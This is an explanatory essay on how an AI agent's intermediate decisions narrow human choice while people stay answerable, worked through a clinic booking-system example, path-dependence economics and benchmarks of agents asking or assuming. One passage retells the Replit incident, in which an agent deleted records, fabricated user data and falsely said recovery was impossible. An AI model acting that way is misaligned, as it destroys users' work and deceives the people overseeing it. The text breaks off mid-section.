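# Responsibility cascades in agentic AI: how an AI system's intermediate decisions narrow human choice, and who answers for the result

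## What a responsibility cascade is

A responsibility cascade is a sequence in which an AI agent's decisions progressively narrow what a person can still choose, while that person remains answerable for the outcome. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses and takes at least some actions without anyone approving each one. People give agents whole projects, such as building a piece of software, writing a research report or booking a trip. The agent settles many questions that the user never thought about, and its later work depends on the answers. By the time the user looks at the result, changing one early answer can mean redoing most of the project.

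Suppose the manager of a small clinic asks an agent to build an appointment-booking system. Patients should be able to book, move and cancel visits from any phone, reminders should go out by text message, and nobody should need a password. She doesn't say how the software should tell one patient from another, because the question has not occurred to her. The agent has to settle this before the software can store any appointments, so early on it decides to identify each patient by mobile number. The choice looks reasonable because almost every patient has a number, the clinic already has most of them on file, and the reminders require them anyway.

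The agent then builds the rest of the system on it. The database files each record under a mobile number, and patients log in with a code sent to that number. The agent matches the clinic's old appointment book to the new records by number, and the reception screen looks patients up the same way. The manager tests the finished system by booking a visit, receiving a reminder and cancelling the visit, then approves the launch. Some weeks later, a woman registers with the phone she shares with her father, an existing patient. The software finds a record under that number and opens it instead of creating a new one, as designed. Father and daughter now share one history, with her allergy note beside his appointments, and the family complains to the manager. Someone has to read every entry to work out whose it was. Preventing the same problem for other families requires giving every patient a new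 identifier and rewriting the login, the reminders, the import and the reception screen.

Her opening request was the initial guidance, meaning the goal, constraints and preferences a person gives before the agent starts. The choice of mobile numbers was an intermediate decision, meaning one the agent makes between the initial guidance and the delivered result.

OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (December 2023) describes agentic systems as ones that "pursue complex goals with limited direct supervision". *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) emphasizes continuation, as when a coding agent inspects a body of code, edits several files, runs tests and revises its work without the user approving each action. This reduced supervision is part of the product, so the missing approvals are not simply a defect. An agent that stopped to ask the clinic manager about every file would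 save her very little time.

The words "agent" and "decision" can suggest a colleague who could take the blame. Chan and colleagues hold in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) that attributing agency to a system "in no way shifts moral responsibility from humans onto that system". "Decision" should be read just as narrowly, to mean only that the software could have done something else and that later work depends on what it did. The word implies nothing about whether the software deliberates.

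People often describe the division of labour as the person deciding the ends and the agent choosing the means. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, describe research agents this way, with the agent choosing and weighing the sources while the user decides the purpose of the research and how to use its results. The line is harder to draw in the clinic example, where the database identifier was clearly a means but also determined who counts as one patient.

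### Four conditions

The option set contains the outcomes still reachable at a given step without unacceptable delay, expense or harm. The reversal cost is the time, money or harm needed to undo a decision and everything built on it. On the first day, the manager could have had a separate record for every patient with almost no extra work or expense. After launch, the same outcome requires a partial rebuild and a lot of careful reading. Economists and historians call this dependence on earlier choices path dependence.

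A responsibility cascade then needs four things at once:

- The initial guidance leaves open questions that matter to the outcome.
- The agent's intermediate decisions remove outcomes from the option set, or raise the reversal cost of getting back to them.
- The person does not understand, while it would still help, what those decisions removed.
- The person still answers for the result.

Nothing on the list requires the agent to make an error. Every part of the booking system works as designed, and a clinic in a town where nobody shares a phone might use it for years without trouble.

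Dropping the conditions one at a time shows what each contributes. Suppose first that the manager had herself asked for patients to be identified by mobile number. The two records would still merge, but she would have made the decisive choice and the agent would only have carried it out. This would be ordinary delegation with a bad instruction.

Now suppose the manager left the matter open, and the agent gave every patient a hidden record number and used the phone only for login. A daughter who shares her father's phone would land on the wrong screen, someone would complain, and the fix would take an afternoon. The manager neither made nor understood the choice, but the mistake is easy to reverse.

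A real incident falls close to that line. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) retells Fortune's account of an investor who spent days building a prototype on a contacts database with Replit's coding agent. On the ninth day the agent deleted 1,206 executive records, fabricated four thousand user records, and falsely told him that the data could not be recovered. Huang argues that users authorise a task, agents choose individual operations, and the consequences add up to an outcome that nobody authorised as such. This describes the clinic better than the Replit case, where the investor had written his key constraints in capital letters and the data still existed. Misconduct and a false report explain at least as much of the Replit case as open guidance and lost options do. The false report still bears on the option set, because a person who wrongly believes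 that recovery is impossible will not attempt it.

The condition about understanding is the most open to interpretation. Suppose the agent had stopped before building anything on the mobile number and explained that relatives with one phone would share a record and that a later change would be expensive. If the manager had then gone ahead to meet an opening date, she would have made an informed commitment, as people often do when they sign a lease. She needed to know the consequence for families, which she could not have learned from a glance at a column of phone numbers in a database. In larger projects, even the sequence of decisions is hard to recover. In Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes an agent that spreads one task over thousands of subagents, so that by the end no human can easily reconstruct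 that sequence. He is predicting this difficulty and offers no measurement of it.

The daughter does not meet the last condition. The agent's decision harmed her by narrowing her choices too, since she cannot get a record of her own, but she gave no guidance, approved nothing and owes nobody an explanation. Students can fall between her position and the manager's. *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?* (2026) describes a learner who follows a recommended pathway that later limits her courses, her career or her time to degree, and raises the question of whether she chose the path, the model shaped the choice, the designer constrained the alternatives or the institution's policy set the options. The learner lives with the result, but it is much less clear whether she must also justify it.

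A single costly step is not a cascade either. Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Agentic AI*, give the example of an agent that books a non-refundable flight for a traveller. On its own, the booking is a single loss with a known price. It starts to become a cascade when the agent reserves hotels, tours and restaurants around those dates, because changing the flight then means changing those bookings too.

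### What "responsible" can mean

The manager "answers for" the merged record, a phrase that can mean several things. Causal responsibility means having helped bring about the outcome. Role responsibility means the duties a position carries before anything goes wrong, such as a clinic manager's duty to keep patients' records separate. Answerability is the duty to explain and justify what happened, and a person can have it without being to blame. Blame is the judgement that someone did wrong, which usually presupposes that they had some control over the events and some chance of foreseeing them. Liability is the legal duty to compensate or bear a penalty, and the law sometimes imposes it on parties whom nobody blames.

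Causal responsibility can be defined precisely, but the definition settles little. *Responsibility and blame*, by the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, gives a cause the degree of responsibility 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that must change before changing that cause alone would change the outcome. In an election decided by one vote, k is 0 and each voter on the winning side scores 1. If two children throw stones at a bottle and either stone would have broken it, the outcome depends on one child's throw only once the other's is removed, so k is 1 and each child scores 1/2.

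In the clinic case, the agent's choice of identifier, the manager's approval and the family's shared phone each have a degree of responsibility of 1, because a different identifier, a refusal to approve the system or a second phone would have kept the records separate. These equal scores cannot show who is to blame, and Chockler and Halpern do not use them for that. They define the degree of blame separately, as the degree of responsibility that a person should have expected her action to have, given the situations she considered possible and how likely she thought each was. A manager who never thought of shared phones therefore has a degree of blame of zero. Her score rises if it is calculated from the beliefs a careful manager would have held, so the question becomes what a careful manager would have known.

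People assign causal responsibility less evenly than the formula does. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found that when a human set both the goal and the means, participants assigned the human more causal responsibility than the AI, even though the AI acted closer in time to the outcome. When the roles were swapped, participants still judged the human to be more of a cause than an AI that took the same action. Adding the system's developer to the scenario reduced the responsibility participants assigned to the user but didn't change the AI's share. The clinic manager set a goal and left most of the means open, so the finding about goal and means does not apply directly to her. But the role-swap result suggests that people may still see her as the main cause because she is human.

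This is a reason to include only answerability in the definition. Porter, Ryan and Habli, in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, point out that keeping a human in the loop can leave the nearest operator unfairly blamed and liable for malfunctions they could barely control or know about. If "responsibility cascade" meant that the manager was at fault, the definition would settle the hardest question in advance. She owes the family an explanation, but she may or may not deserve blame. There may also be what philosophers call a responsibility gap, a harm for which no one meets the conditions of moral responsibility.

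### The phrase and its neighbours

"Responsibility cascade" is not a settled term in law, philosophy or computer science, and it has no known originator, though the pattern is much easier to find than the phrase. In *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI*, Mukherjee and Chang (2025) write that human oversight dominates while the user sets the goal, and that the AI takes increasing control during execution. They imagine an agent that studies climate policy. It may produce an econometric analysis or a sociopolitical one, depending on which sources it happens to pick in its first search, because that selection biases everything after it. In a 2026 article, they call such behaviour path-dependent and add that the probabilities compound from step to step. The climate agent is a thought experiment, so it shows how a cascade could start but not how often this happens.

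Mukherjee and Chang call this behaviour "fluid agency". They argue that it creates a problem for copyright, patent and tort law that they call "unmappability", the practical impossibility of tracing parts of a result to the human or to the machine. The clinic has a different problem. With a good log of the agent's work, the manager could find the step that introduced the mobile number, and she could check her request to confirm that she never mentioned it, but she still cannot get her options back. The reverse also happens. When a person and a model take turns rewriting an essay, the person may lose all track of who wrote what but can still revise any sentence until the deadline.

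Other writers have described parts of the pattern. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) deals with organisations in which agents write code, automated checks test selected properties and people give formal approval. It argues that when people's time and attention are fixed, more automation widens the gap between what they approve and what they understand. This matches the condition about understanding, but options need not close, since each approved change might be trivial to reverse. Artzt and deVadoss's *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* describes something closer to the full pattern, in which later agents treat an upstream fault as fact and turn it into an irreversible action before any human has reviewed the whole chain. The clinic's cascade, however, began with a choice that looked sensible.

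Engineers have used "cascade" for far longer to describe failures in which a local disruption spreads through connected structures. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) applies the word to "reliability cascades", in which a fault such as a parsing failure or a false assurance breaks a sequence of decision, audit and escalation that would otherwise have succeeded. CeRAI's *Governing AI Agents* uses it for harm that spreads through five levels, from an individual to business, society, national security and geopolitics. Both kinds of cascade begin only after something goes wrong.

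The sense of "cascade" most likely to cause confusion concerns AI supply chains, in which one organisation provides a model, another hosts it, and others add filters, databases and an application. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, define the cascade as the process through which these components interact through their inputs and outputs, each affecting how the others handle data. In their example, an employee tells a company's support chatbot that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, another component produces a therapeutic reply, and a passing complaint ends up as a formal report. They call this compounding a "component cascade". They use "stakeholder cascade" to describe the same chain in terms of the organisations that control its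 parts, each of which can typically see only its own portion.

A component cascade in the clinic would differ from the merged records. If the text-message provider began to strip country codes from phone numbers, the login might fail to recognise some patients and create duplicate records for them. The effect would spread from one company's component to another's without any choice by the agent, and restoring the codes would stop it. Merging the father's and daughter's records required no second company and no malfunction. Neumann and Singh expect agents to assemble more of these component chains by selecting tools and services as they work, so the two kinds of cascade can overlap. If the clinic's agent picked the text-message provider, that was also an intermediate decision, and the manager now also answers to patients for what a company she never chose does to their phone numbers.

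## How one decision narrows the next

The standard example of path dependence is the typewriter keyboard layout. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) uses it to show how a remote and partly accidental event can shape an outcome long after the reason for it has gone. Around 1870, a Milwaukee printer named Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his writing machine by trial and error because the typebars, which carried the letters, kept jamming. The gun maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873, and its mechanics finished the layout, moving the R into the top row so that a salesman could type TYPE WRITER from that row alone. At the start of the 1880s, the whole United States had perhaps 5,000 QWERTY machines. Competitors introduced designs without typebars, some of them with a more sensible keyboard. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of those machines began to offer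 QWERTY as well.

David attributes this to touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and used the Remington layout from the start. Offices wanted machines that typists already knew, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices owned. David calls this mutual dependence technical interrelatedness. There were also economies of scale, because each new machine or typist made the layout cheaper for everyone else to use. Retraining a typist was expensive, but a manufacturer could rearrange its keys for very little, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. David calls this quasi-irreversibility.

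The clinic's booking system does not have many buyers, so economies of scale hardly apply, but the other two features do. The database, the import and the reception screen must all identify patients in the same way. When the agent builds the reception screen, making it search by mobile number takes no extra work, whereas changing the identifier means reworking the database. The agent therefore builds the screen to fit the database, and changing the identifier later would break the screen too.

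David compares the spread of QWERTY to drawing balls from an urn. Each time someone draws a ball, they put it back and add another of the same colour. If the urn starts with one red and one white ball and the first draw is red, the chance of red rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and a second red raises it to 3/4. By the hundredth draw, one more ball shifts the chance of red by less than a percentage point.

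### Arthur's adoption model

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, studied the same process in a model simple enough to follow by hand. He had worked it out six years earlier in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Two new technologies, A and B, compete. Buyers arrive one at a time, and each must choose a technology at once and keep it. Half the buyers, type R, naturally prefer A, and the other half, type S, prefer B. Each buyer's payoff has a fixed part and a part that depends on how many people have already chosen the same technology:

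| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| R-buyer | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| S-buyer | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adopters of A and B. R-buyers lean towards A (a_R > b_R), and S-buyers lean towards B (b_S > a_S). When r and s are positive, each technology becomes more attractive as more people use it, which economists call increasing returns.

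Let d be A's lead, n_A − n_B. At first, every R-buyer takes A and raises d by one, and every S-buyer takes B and lowers it by one. The next buyer is equally likely to be either type, so d follows a symmetric random walk. But if A gets far enough ahead, even an S-buyer does better with A. In *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, the payoffs imply that this happens once d exceeds (b_S − a_S)/s. From then on, both types choose A and its lead can only grow. Likewise, R-buyers switch to B once B's lead exceeds (a_R − b_R)/r. A random walk between two such barriers eventually reaches one of them with probability one.

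Suppose each earlier adopter adds 1 to the payoff, R-buyers get an extra 4.5 from A, and S-buyers get an extra 9.5 from B. B then wins as soon as it leads by 5, and A wins as soon as it leads by 10. From a level start A wins one time in three, and the market tips after 50 purchases on average. Apart from rounding to whole buyers, A's chance is

s(a_R − b_R) / [s(a_R − b_R) + r(b_S − a_S)].

An observer who knows every buyer's preferences can calculate these odds but can't predict the winner, because that depends on who happens to arrive first. If r and s are negative, so that popularity makes a technology less attractive, the barriers push the walk back towards the middle, and the market settles near an even split whatever the order of arrival.

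Arthur also considers a market in which all buyers are alike. The first buyer chooses the technology with the higher initial payoff, which raises that payoff further, and everyone else follows. Chance plays no part, and if the other technology would have improved faster, buyers never find out. The clinic looks more like this market than like the random walk. One agent had to identify patients in the database, then in the import, and then on the reception screen. Once it had used the mobile number in the database, the mobile number was always the easier choice. A small subsidy could change the first purchase in such a market but would have no effect after the hundredth. Similarly, one more sentence in the manager's opening request could have changed the identifier with almost no extra work.

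### When an early choice is a mistake

The model doesn't imply that path dependence is bad in itself. In *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1995) questioned whether markets lock in to choices that people already know to be wrong. They divided path dependence into three degrees, by how much of a mistake the early choice was.

In first-degree path dependence, an early action puts people on a path that is hard to leave but as good as any other. Liebowitz and Margolis give the example of a man who parts his hair on the left for life because of a whim. The clinic's agent might likewise store every date with the day before the month. Changing the format later would be tedious, and nobody would have a reason to do it.

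In second-degree path dependence, the chosen path turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time. Suppose the clinic had treated only adults with their own phones, then a year later unexpectedly took over a children's practice whose patients all had a parent's number on file. The manager would regret using mobile numbers as the identifier, but the choice would have been reasonable given what anyone knew when it was made.

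Third-degree path dependence is an avoidable error, in which a better alternative was feasible and people could have recognised it. The merged records are an example. The receptionist probably knew that some families share a phone, and adding a separate record number on the first day would have taken almost no work. The receptionist knew nothing about the database, however, so no one person had all the relevant information. Liebowitz and Margolis allow for such scattered knowledge. In one of their illustrations, most buyers of video recorders prefer the Beta format, but none of them realises that the others do too, and the market settles on VHS. They add that a better outcome was never a real alternative if finding and arranging it would have taken too many resources, but in the clinic one question would have been enough.

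Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that third-degree cases, in which people are locked in to an avoidable error, are common in markets. In one of Arthur's numerical examples, the first adopter gets 10 from technology A and only 4 from B, although B becomes the better choice once enough people use it. If buyers can see this coming and will share in the later gains, they choose B from the start. If nobody can see it, choosing A was not an avoidable error. Lock-in to a known mistake therefore requires somebody who knows that B is better and fails to profit from knowing it. Liebowitz and Margolis imagine A and B as rival towns trying to attract firms. With 100 firms expected, a landowner in B could afford to offer early arrivals up to 2,090 in inducements, compared with 1,450 for a landowner in A, so B should win. This can't happen in Arthur's model, which assumes that nobody owns or prices the technologies.

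The historical evidence is weaker than the fame of the examples suggests. Liebowitz and Margolis found little technical difference between Beta and VHS except that the larger VHS cassette recorded for longer, though IIASA, the institute that issued Arthur's working paper, still describes Beta as technologically better. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but VHS outsold it within months of arriving. Liebowitz and Margolis also reject David's account of QWERTY, and Kay's *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY* (2013) found the layout and its foreign variants to be efficient adaptations to their users' needs. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for the effect in laboratory markets in 2009 and, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), found no example of people staying with an inferior product. David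 wrote in 1985 that his story could not establish how much of the world works this way.

This dispute applies only partly to the clinic. No owner of the record-number design would profit from persuading the manager to adopt it, so the market remedy is missing. But she doesn't face the coordination problem that is supposed to keep typists on QWERTY, because she can order a rebuild without anyone else's agreement. Her obstacles are the cost of the rebuild and, before launch, not knowing that she needed one.

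In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, David (2000) objects that the three degrees sort outcomes by efficiency, whereas path dependence is a property of the process. He defines a path-dependent process as one that cannot escape the effects of its history, whether the result is good or bad. He adds that the cost of repair may have been avoidable. If rebuilding the booking system would cost more than all the mix-ups it would prevent, leaving it alone is efficient, but the clinic still bears a loss it could have avoided on the first day. Liebowitz and Margolis's definition covers this case too, since it includes improvements that were feasible only in the past. David's example is the year-2000 problem, in which programmers had to repair existing software although other data formats might have been trivial to modify.

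People often patch such mistakes, as David notes. The clinic's receptionist might start typing "daughter" in front of some entries. This would make the problem bearable, but whoever eventually did the rebuild would have one more thing to untangle.

### The option set and the cost of going back

Liebowitz and Margolis define path dependence formally by saying that an action at one time affects the set of choices available later. For a single project, it helps to add costs. Let C(o, t) be the least it would cost, at step t, to reach outcome o from the project as it then stands, and let B be the most that the person could accept. The option set at step t is

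S(t) = { o : C(o, t) ≤ B }.

The reversal cost of a decision i, written R(i, t), is the least cost at step t of reaching a working project in which i was decided the other way. Money, delay and harm don't convert neatly into one another, so in practice B is several separate limits.

An option can close without anyone deciding to close it, as some invented figures illustrate. On the first day, changing the identifier takes ten minutes. The login, the reminders, the import and the reception screen each add five hours of rework, so the change takes about 20 hours just before launch. After a month of use, someone must also sort out the mixed histories, which takes another 40 hours. If the manager can spare 30 hours, she can still choose separate records until launch but loses that option at some point in the following month, even though nobody makes a new decision about the identifier in that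 time.

Reversal cost is therefore a matter of degree. *The economics of path-dependence in industrial organization* (Antonelli, 1997) defines path dependence in these terms: small events have lasting consequences that later action can modify only to a limited extent. The option set can also grow again, because a bigger budget raises B and better tools lower C. An agent that wrote the login can presumably rewrite it overnight, but making code easier to produce does much less to reduce the hours a person must spend matching allergy notes to the right people.

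Some decisions narrow later choices permanently because no amount of work can undo them. For example, the agent might delete the only copy of the old appointment book after a faulty import, or text one patient's details to another. People can often spot these acts in advance because they look drastic.

The buildup of dependent work is harder to notice. The agent can still change the identifier at every stage, and each new component adds only a few hours to the time that change would take. The manager could watch the whole project without seeing a moment when an option was lost.

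When an agent's decision commits the clinic to a third party, reversing it depends partly on that party. If the agent signs a two-year contract with a text-message provider, the clinic needs that company's consent to leave early, even if the code is easy to change. Railways show the same effect on a larger scale. As *Path Dependence* explains, a track gauge is worth more to a railway when more of the connecting lines use it, so a railway that changes gauge alone loses some of that value.

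Finally, the agent may never generate an alternative. It shows the manager one finished booking system and no version with separate record numbers, so she has nothing to compare it with. *Does the human still make the decision?*, a post by benjosaur, a blogger who builds software in government, describes how this could happen in public consultations. If an AI system sorts the public's responses into themes, officials still make the final policy decision, but the themes have already influenced which policies look reasonable. A different and equally defensible set of themes might have led to a different decision. benjosaur concedes that human readers would also have differed among themselves, so a different result doesn't by itself prove a loss of human agency.

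Defining the option set by cost leaves out this last kind of narrowing. The manager could easily have afforded separate records on the day she tested the system, but she didn't know they were an option, so she didn't choose them.

### Counting what is left

Suppose the booking system requires ten design decisions with two possible answers each, which allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible systems. The manager's request for reminders by text message rather than email, and for no patient passwords, fixes two of the answers and leaves 256 systems. Suppose also that on the first day the agent could build any of these at an acceptable cost.

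The agent then files every record under a mobile number. This settles one decision and, because of how the agent builds the database, forces two more. Matching old appointments by name and date of birth, or letting reception search that way, would now take more rework than the clinic would accept. Only 32 possible systems remain, and the agent makes the other five decisions before delivering one of them.

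Information theory measures choices like these in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely alternatives. Picking one system out of 1,024 takes ten bits. The manager supplied two, the identifier choice used three, and the agent's remaining decisions used five. Her approval at the end is a yes or a no, which carries at most one bit. It carries less when the answer is predictable. If she is 95% likely to approve, the average is

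−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits.

Her yes-or-no answer can carry at most one bit of information, but choosing among the 256 systems that her request left open would have taken eight bits. If she says no, the clinic keeps its old appointment book until someone explains what to change, so that answer doesn't select a different system either. An explanation can carry much more than one bit, so the limit comes from asking her a yes-or-no question.

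Counting is seriously flawed because it treats all decisions alike. If one of the ten decisions is the colour of the confirmation button, settling it halves the number of possible systems, just as settling the login method does. The count also depends on how finely someone divides the work. Listing the button's size and shape as separate decisions adds two bits but changes nothing the manager cares about.

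All 32 remaining systems merge the records of relatives who share a phone, so the best of them is much worse for the manager than the best of the original 256. The agent's choice of identifier sharply lowers the value of the best outcome she can still reach, while its choice of colour barely changes it. Measuring that loss requires someone to value the outcomes, and she could not have valued separate records properly until somebody mentioned shared phones.

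### Measuring a person's share of a decision

The same mathematics can describe how far a person's action depends on a machine's output. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, study cases in which a system classifies an item and a person then acts on it. They define the person's causal responsibility as

Resp(X) = H(X | Y) / H(X),

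where X is the person's action and Y is the system's classification. H(X) is the entropy of the action, meaning how uncertain it is beforehand, in bits. H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the system's classification. A person whose action always follows from the system's output scores 0, and a person whose actions are unrelated to it scores 1. Suppose a system marks half of all items as faulty, and an inspector agrees with it nine times in ten whichever way it classifies them. H(X) is then 1 bit and H(X | Y) is about 0.47 bits, so the inspector's share is 47%.

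Douer and Meyer tested the measure on Tel Aviv University students playing factory inspectors. The students judged from the height of a rectangle on a screen whether it was an intact or a defective item. Defective items tended to be taller, but the two groups overlapped. A red or green square showed an automatic classifier's verdict. In the first experiment, 60 students each worked with an accurate classifier and a less accurate one. Half of them had rectangles that were easy to tell apart, and half had hard ones. In the second experiment, 30 students had the hard rectangles and two accurate classifiers. One of these was set to miss almost no defects, and it wrongly flagged 65% of intact items, compared with 13% for the other.

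| Student's own accuracy | Classifier | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Low | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| High | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| High | Accurate | 47% | 60% |
| Low (second experiment) | Accurate | 12% | 43% |
| Low (second experiment) | Accurate, many false alarms | 73% | 85% |

The predicted share is what an inspector would have if they combined both sources of information perfectly. The measured shares followed the predictions closely across the six conditions, with a correlation of 0.98. The large exception was students with poor accuracy and a good classifier, who kept three to four times the predicted share. In the first experiment, this made them less accurate than the classifier alone. The students' ratings of their own contribution tracked the measured shares well.

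These students saw every rectangle and learned after each trial whether they had been right. The clinic manager had no similar view of the identifier and got no feedback on it until a family complained. Douer and Meyer conclude that placing a person in the loop doesn't guarantee that the person will contribute meaningfully. Their results support this when the system is much more capable than the person, although the students contributed more than the theory recommends.

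The formula also gives odd results. A manager who approves or refuses by tossing a coin scores 1, because the coin has nothing to do with the agent's output. For a manager who approves everything, H(X) is zero and the ratio is undefined. It matters more for a cascade that the formula measures one decision at a time. The manager could judge the finished system entirely independently and score 1 on the approval, even though the agent had already chosen which of 256 systems she was judging.

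### What an open choice is worth

Keeping a choice open usually means giving something up, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what one expects to learn. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using decisions such as whether to develop a natural area. Nobody can undo the development, but someone who leaves the land alone can still develop it later. If better information may arrive in the meantime, comparing only today's expected benefits makes immediate development look better than it is, even to a decision-maker who doesn't mind risk. Economists call the value this comparison omits quasi-option value.

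Suppose the mobile-number design is simpler to run, and is worth 10 more to the clinic than record numbers if few families share a phone but 20 less if many do. The manager thinks there is a 70% chance that few do. Committing to mobile numbers has an expected advantage of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, so she would choose them if she had to decide now. If she first spends a week finding out, she can choose mobile numbers when few families share and record numbers when many do, which has an expected advantage of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The difference of 6 is the quasi-option value, which is the largest loss from the delay that she should accept.

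This figure assumes that she can't switch afterwards. If switching later meant losing only 2, she could commit at once and change course if the news was bad, for an expected 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4. Waiting would then gain her only 0.6. Pausing is most useful when a decision is hard to reverse and the missing information is easy to get. The choice of identifier was hard to reverse, and the receptionist could have answered the question in a minute. Asking about the colour of a button isn't worth the interruption.

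Quasi-option value also disappears if nobody uses what they learn. During the week of the build, the manager might have heard about families with one phone, but this would have changed nothing if she didn't know the agent was about to choose an identifier.

### Plans narrow options too

People make plans deliberately, and every plan closes off alternatives, so narrowing the options does not always mean losing control. A manager who announces an opening date gives up all the other dates, but she can then hire staff and tell patients when to come.

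In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argues that commitment is useful because people have limited time to deliberate and need to coordinate with others and with their own later actions. Intentions help because they are fairly stable. Once the manager has settled on 1 March, she stops weighing other dates and starts working out what has to happen in February. Bratman stresses that plans are usually partial. They settle some matters, rule out options that conflict with those decisions, and leave the details for later. A sensible planner can still reconsider when something important changes.

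On Bratman's account, the number of options left isn't enough by itself to tell whether someone has lost control. A manager who knew about shared phones and still chose mobile numbers would have the same 32 systems left, but when a family complained, she could judge whether her reason for the choice still held. The actual manager didn't know the commitment existed, so she had no chance to reconsider it while that was still easy.

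People also delegate parts of their plans without losing control of them. A client can leave the drains to her architect because a good architect recognises which details she would care about and raises them before the builders pour the concrete. Whether an AI agent can fill the same role depends on how it handles questions its instructions leave open.

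## How AI agents settle what their instructions leave open

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers run it inside a harness, a program that carries out the actions the text requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt, which is everything the model will read, from standing instructions, a list of tools, rules about when to seek permission for a command, the folder the agent is working in and finally the user's request. The model then produces either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a command to open a file. If it produces a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This can happen hundreds of times before the model produces a message, which often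 reports on finished work but can also be a question.

The clinic's booking system might pass through this loop as follows:

1. The model reads the manager's request and calls a planning tool to list the subtasks, which are the database, the import, the login, the reminders and the reception screen. The plan doesn't have to mention how to identify patients.
2. It opens the old appointment book and finds a name and a mobile number beside almost every visit.
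3. It writes a file that defines the patient table, with the mobile number as the identifier. Here the agent fills in a preference that the manager never stated.
4. It runs a test that creates a patient and books a visit. The test passes, and the harness adds the result to the prompt.
5. Before writing the login, it opens the database file to see how the system identifies patients, and finds the mobile number.

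By the fifth step, the agent's guess is an established part of the project. Codex labels each message in the prompt by its source, such as the user or the model, but it doesn't label the lines inside a file. Unless the agent added a comment, the line that makes the mobile number the identifier looks the same as it would if the manager had asked for it. In a long project, the prompt can also become too long for the model to read at once. The harness then replaces it with a shorter version, which might keep the choice but omit the fact that the agent made it.

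Agents' plans tend to lack detail where such choices arise. In *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the information needed for a code change three agents had worked out before writing it. Across six models, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, covered an average of 79.7% of the points about where to edit, 64.5% of those about how to make the change, and 41.6% of those about constraints and checks. The other two agents, Codex and OpenCode, showed the same decline from lower starting points. Codex also covered only 41.9% of the points about what the data mean, the kind of question the patient identifier raises. An agent can leave a point out of its plan and still handle it correctly in the code, so these figures don't measure coding mistakes.

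### Asking or assuming

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents notice that information is missing. The researchers took 500 real problem reports from open-source software projects and had GPT-4o write a short version of each that left out most of the detail. Agents built on six models received either the complete report or the short one. Another model, given the complete report, played the user and answered questions from it. When the prompt didn't mention asking questions, the agents almost never asked any. The researchers then tried prompts that ranged from telling the agent it could ask if anything was unclear to telling it that questions were critical to success.

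| Model | Missed questions, mild invitation | Missed questions, strong invitation | Needless questions, strong invitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 66% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 6% | 93% |

The "missed" columns give the share of short reports on which the agent asked nothing, and the last column gives the share of complete reports on which it asked anyway. With the strong invitation, Claude Sonnet 4 did well on both measures. Llama 3.1 asked about almost everything, Qwen 3 Coder never asked at all, and DeepSeek-v2 asked less the more the prompt encouraged it. Still, when the prompt required questions, success rates were up to 74% higher than those of agents that could not ask, and Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 89% as often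 as it did with complete reports.

The measure is somewhat harsh, because Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted only questions asked in the first three turns. An agent that asks nothing also isn't always guessing. Claude Sonnet 4 often made up for a short report by exploring the code at length. The clinic's agent could likewise have searched the old appointment book for two names beside one number, but the receptionist's knowledge of local families was not in any file.

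Those models are now old. In July 2026, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test, reported in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, on maintenance jobs such as deleting old files or restarting a service. They wrote 32 versions of each of 69 tasks, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target and how much damage a mistake could do. The agents worked in sealed copies of a computer system and could run commands without confirmation. They ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4, which are smaller or cheaper than the leading models.

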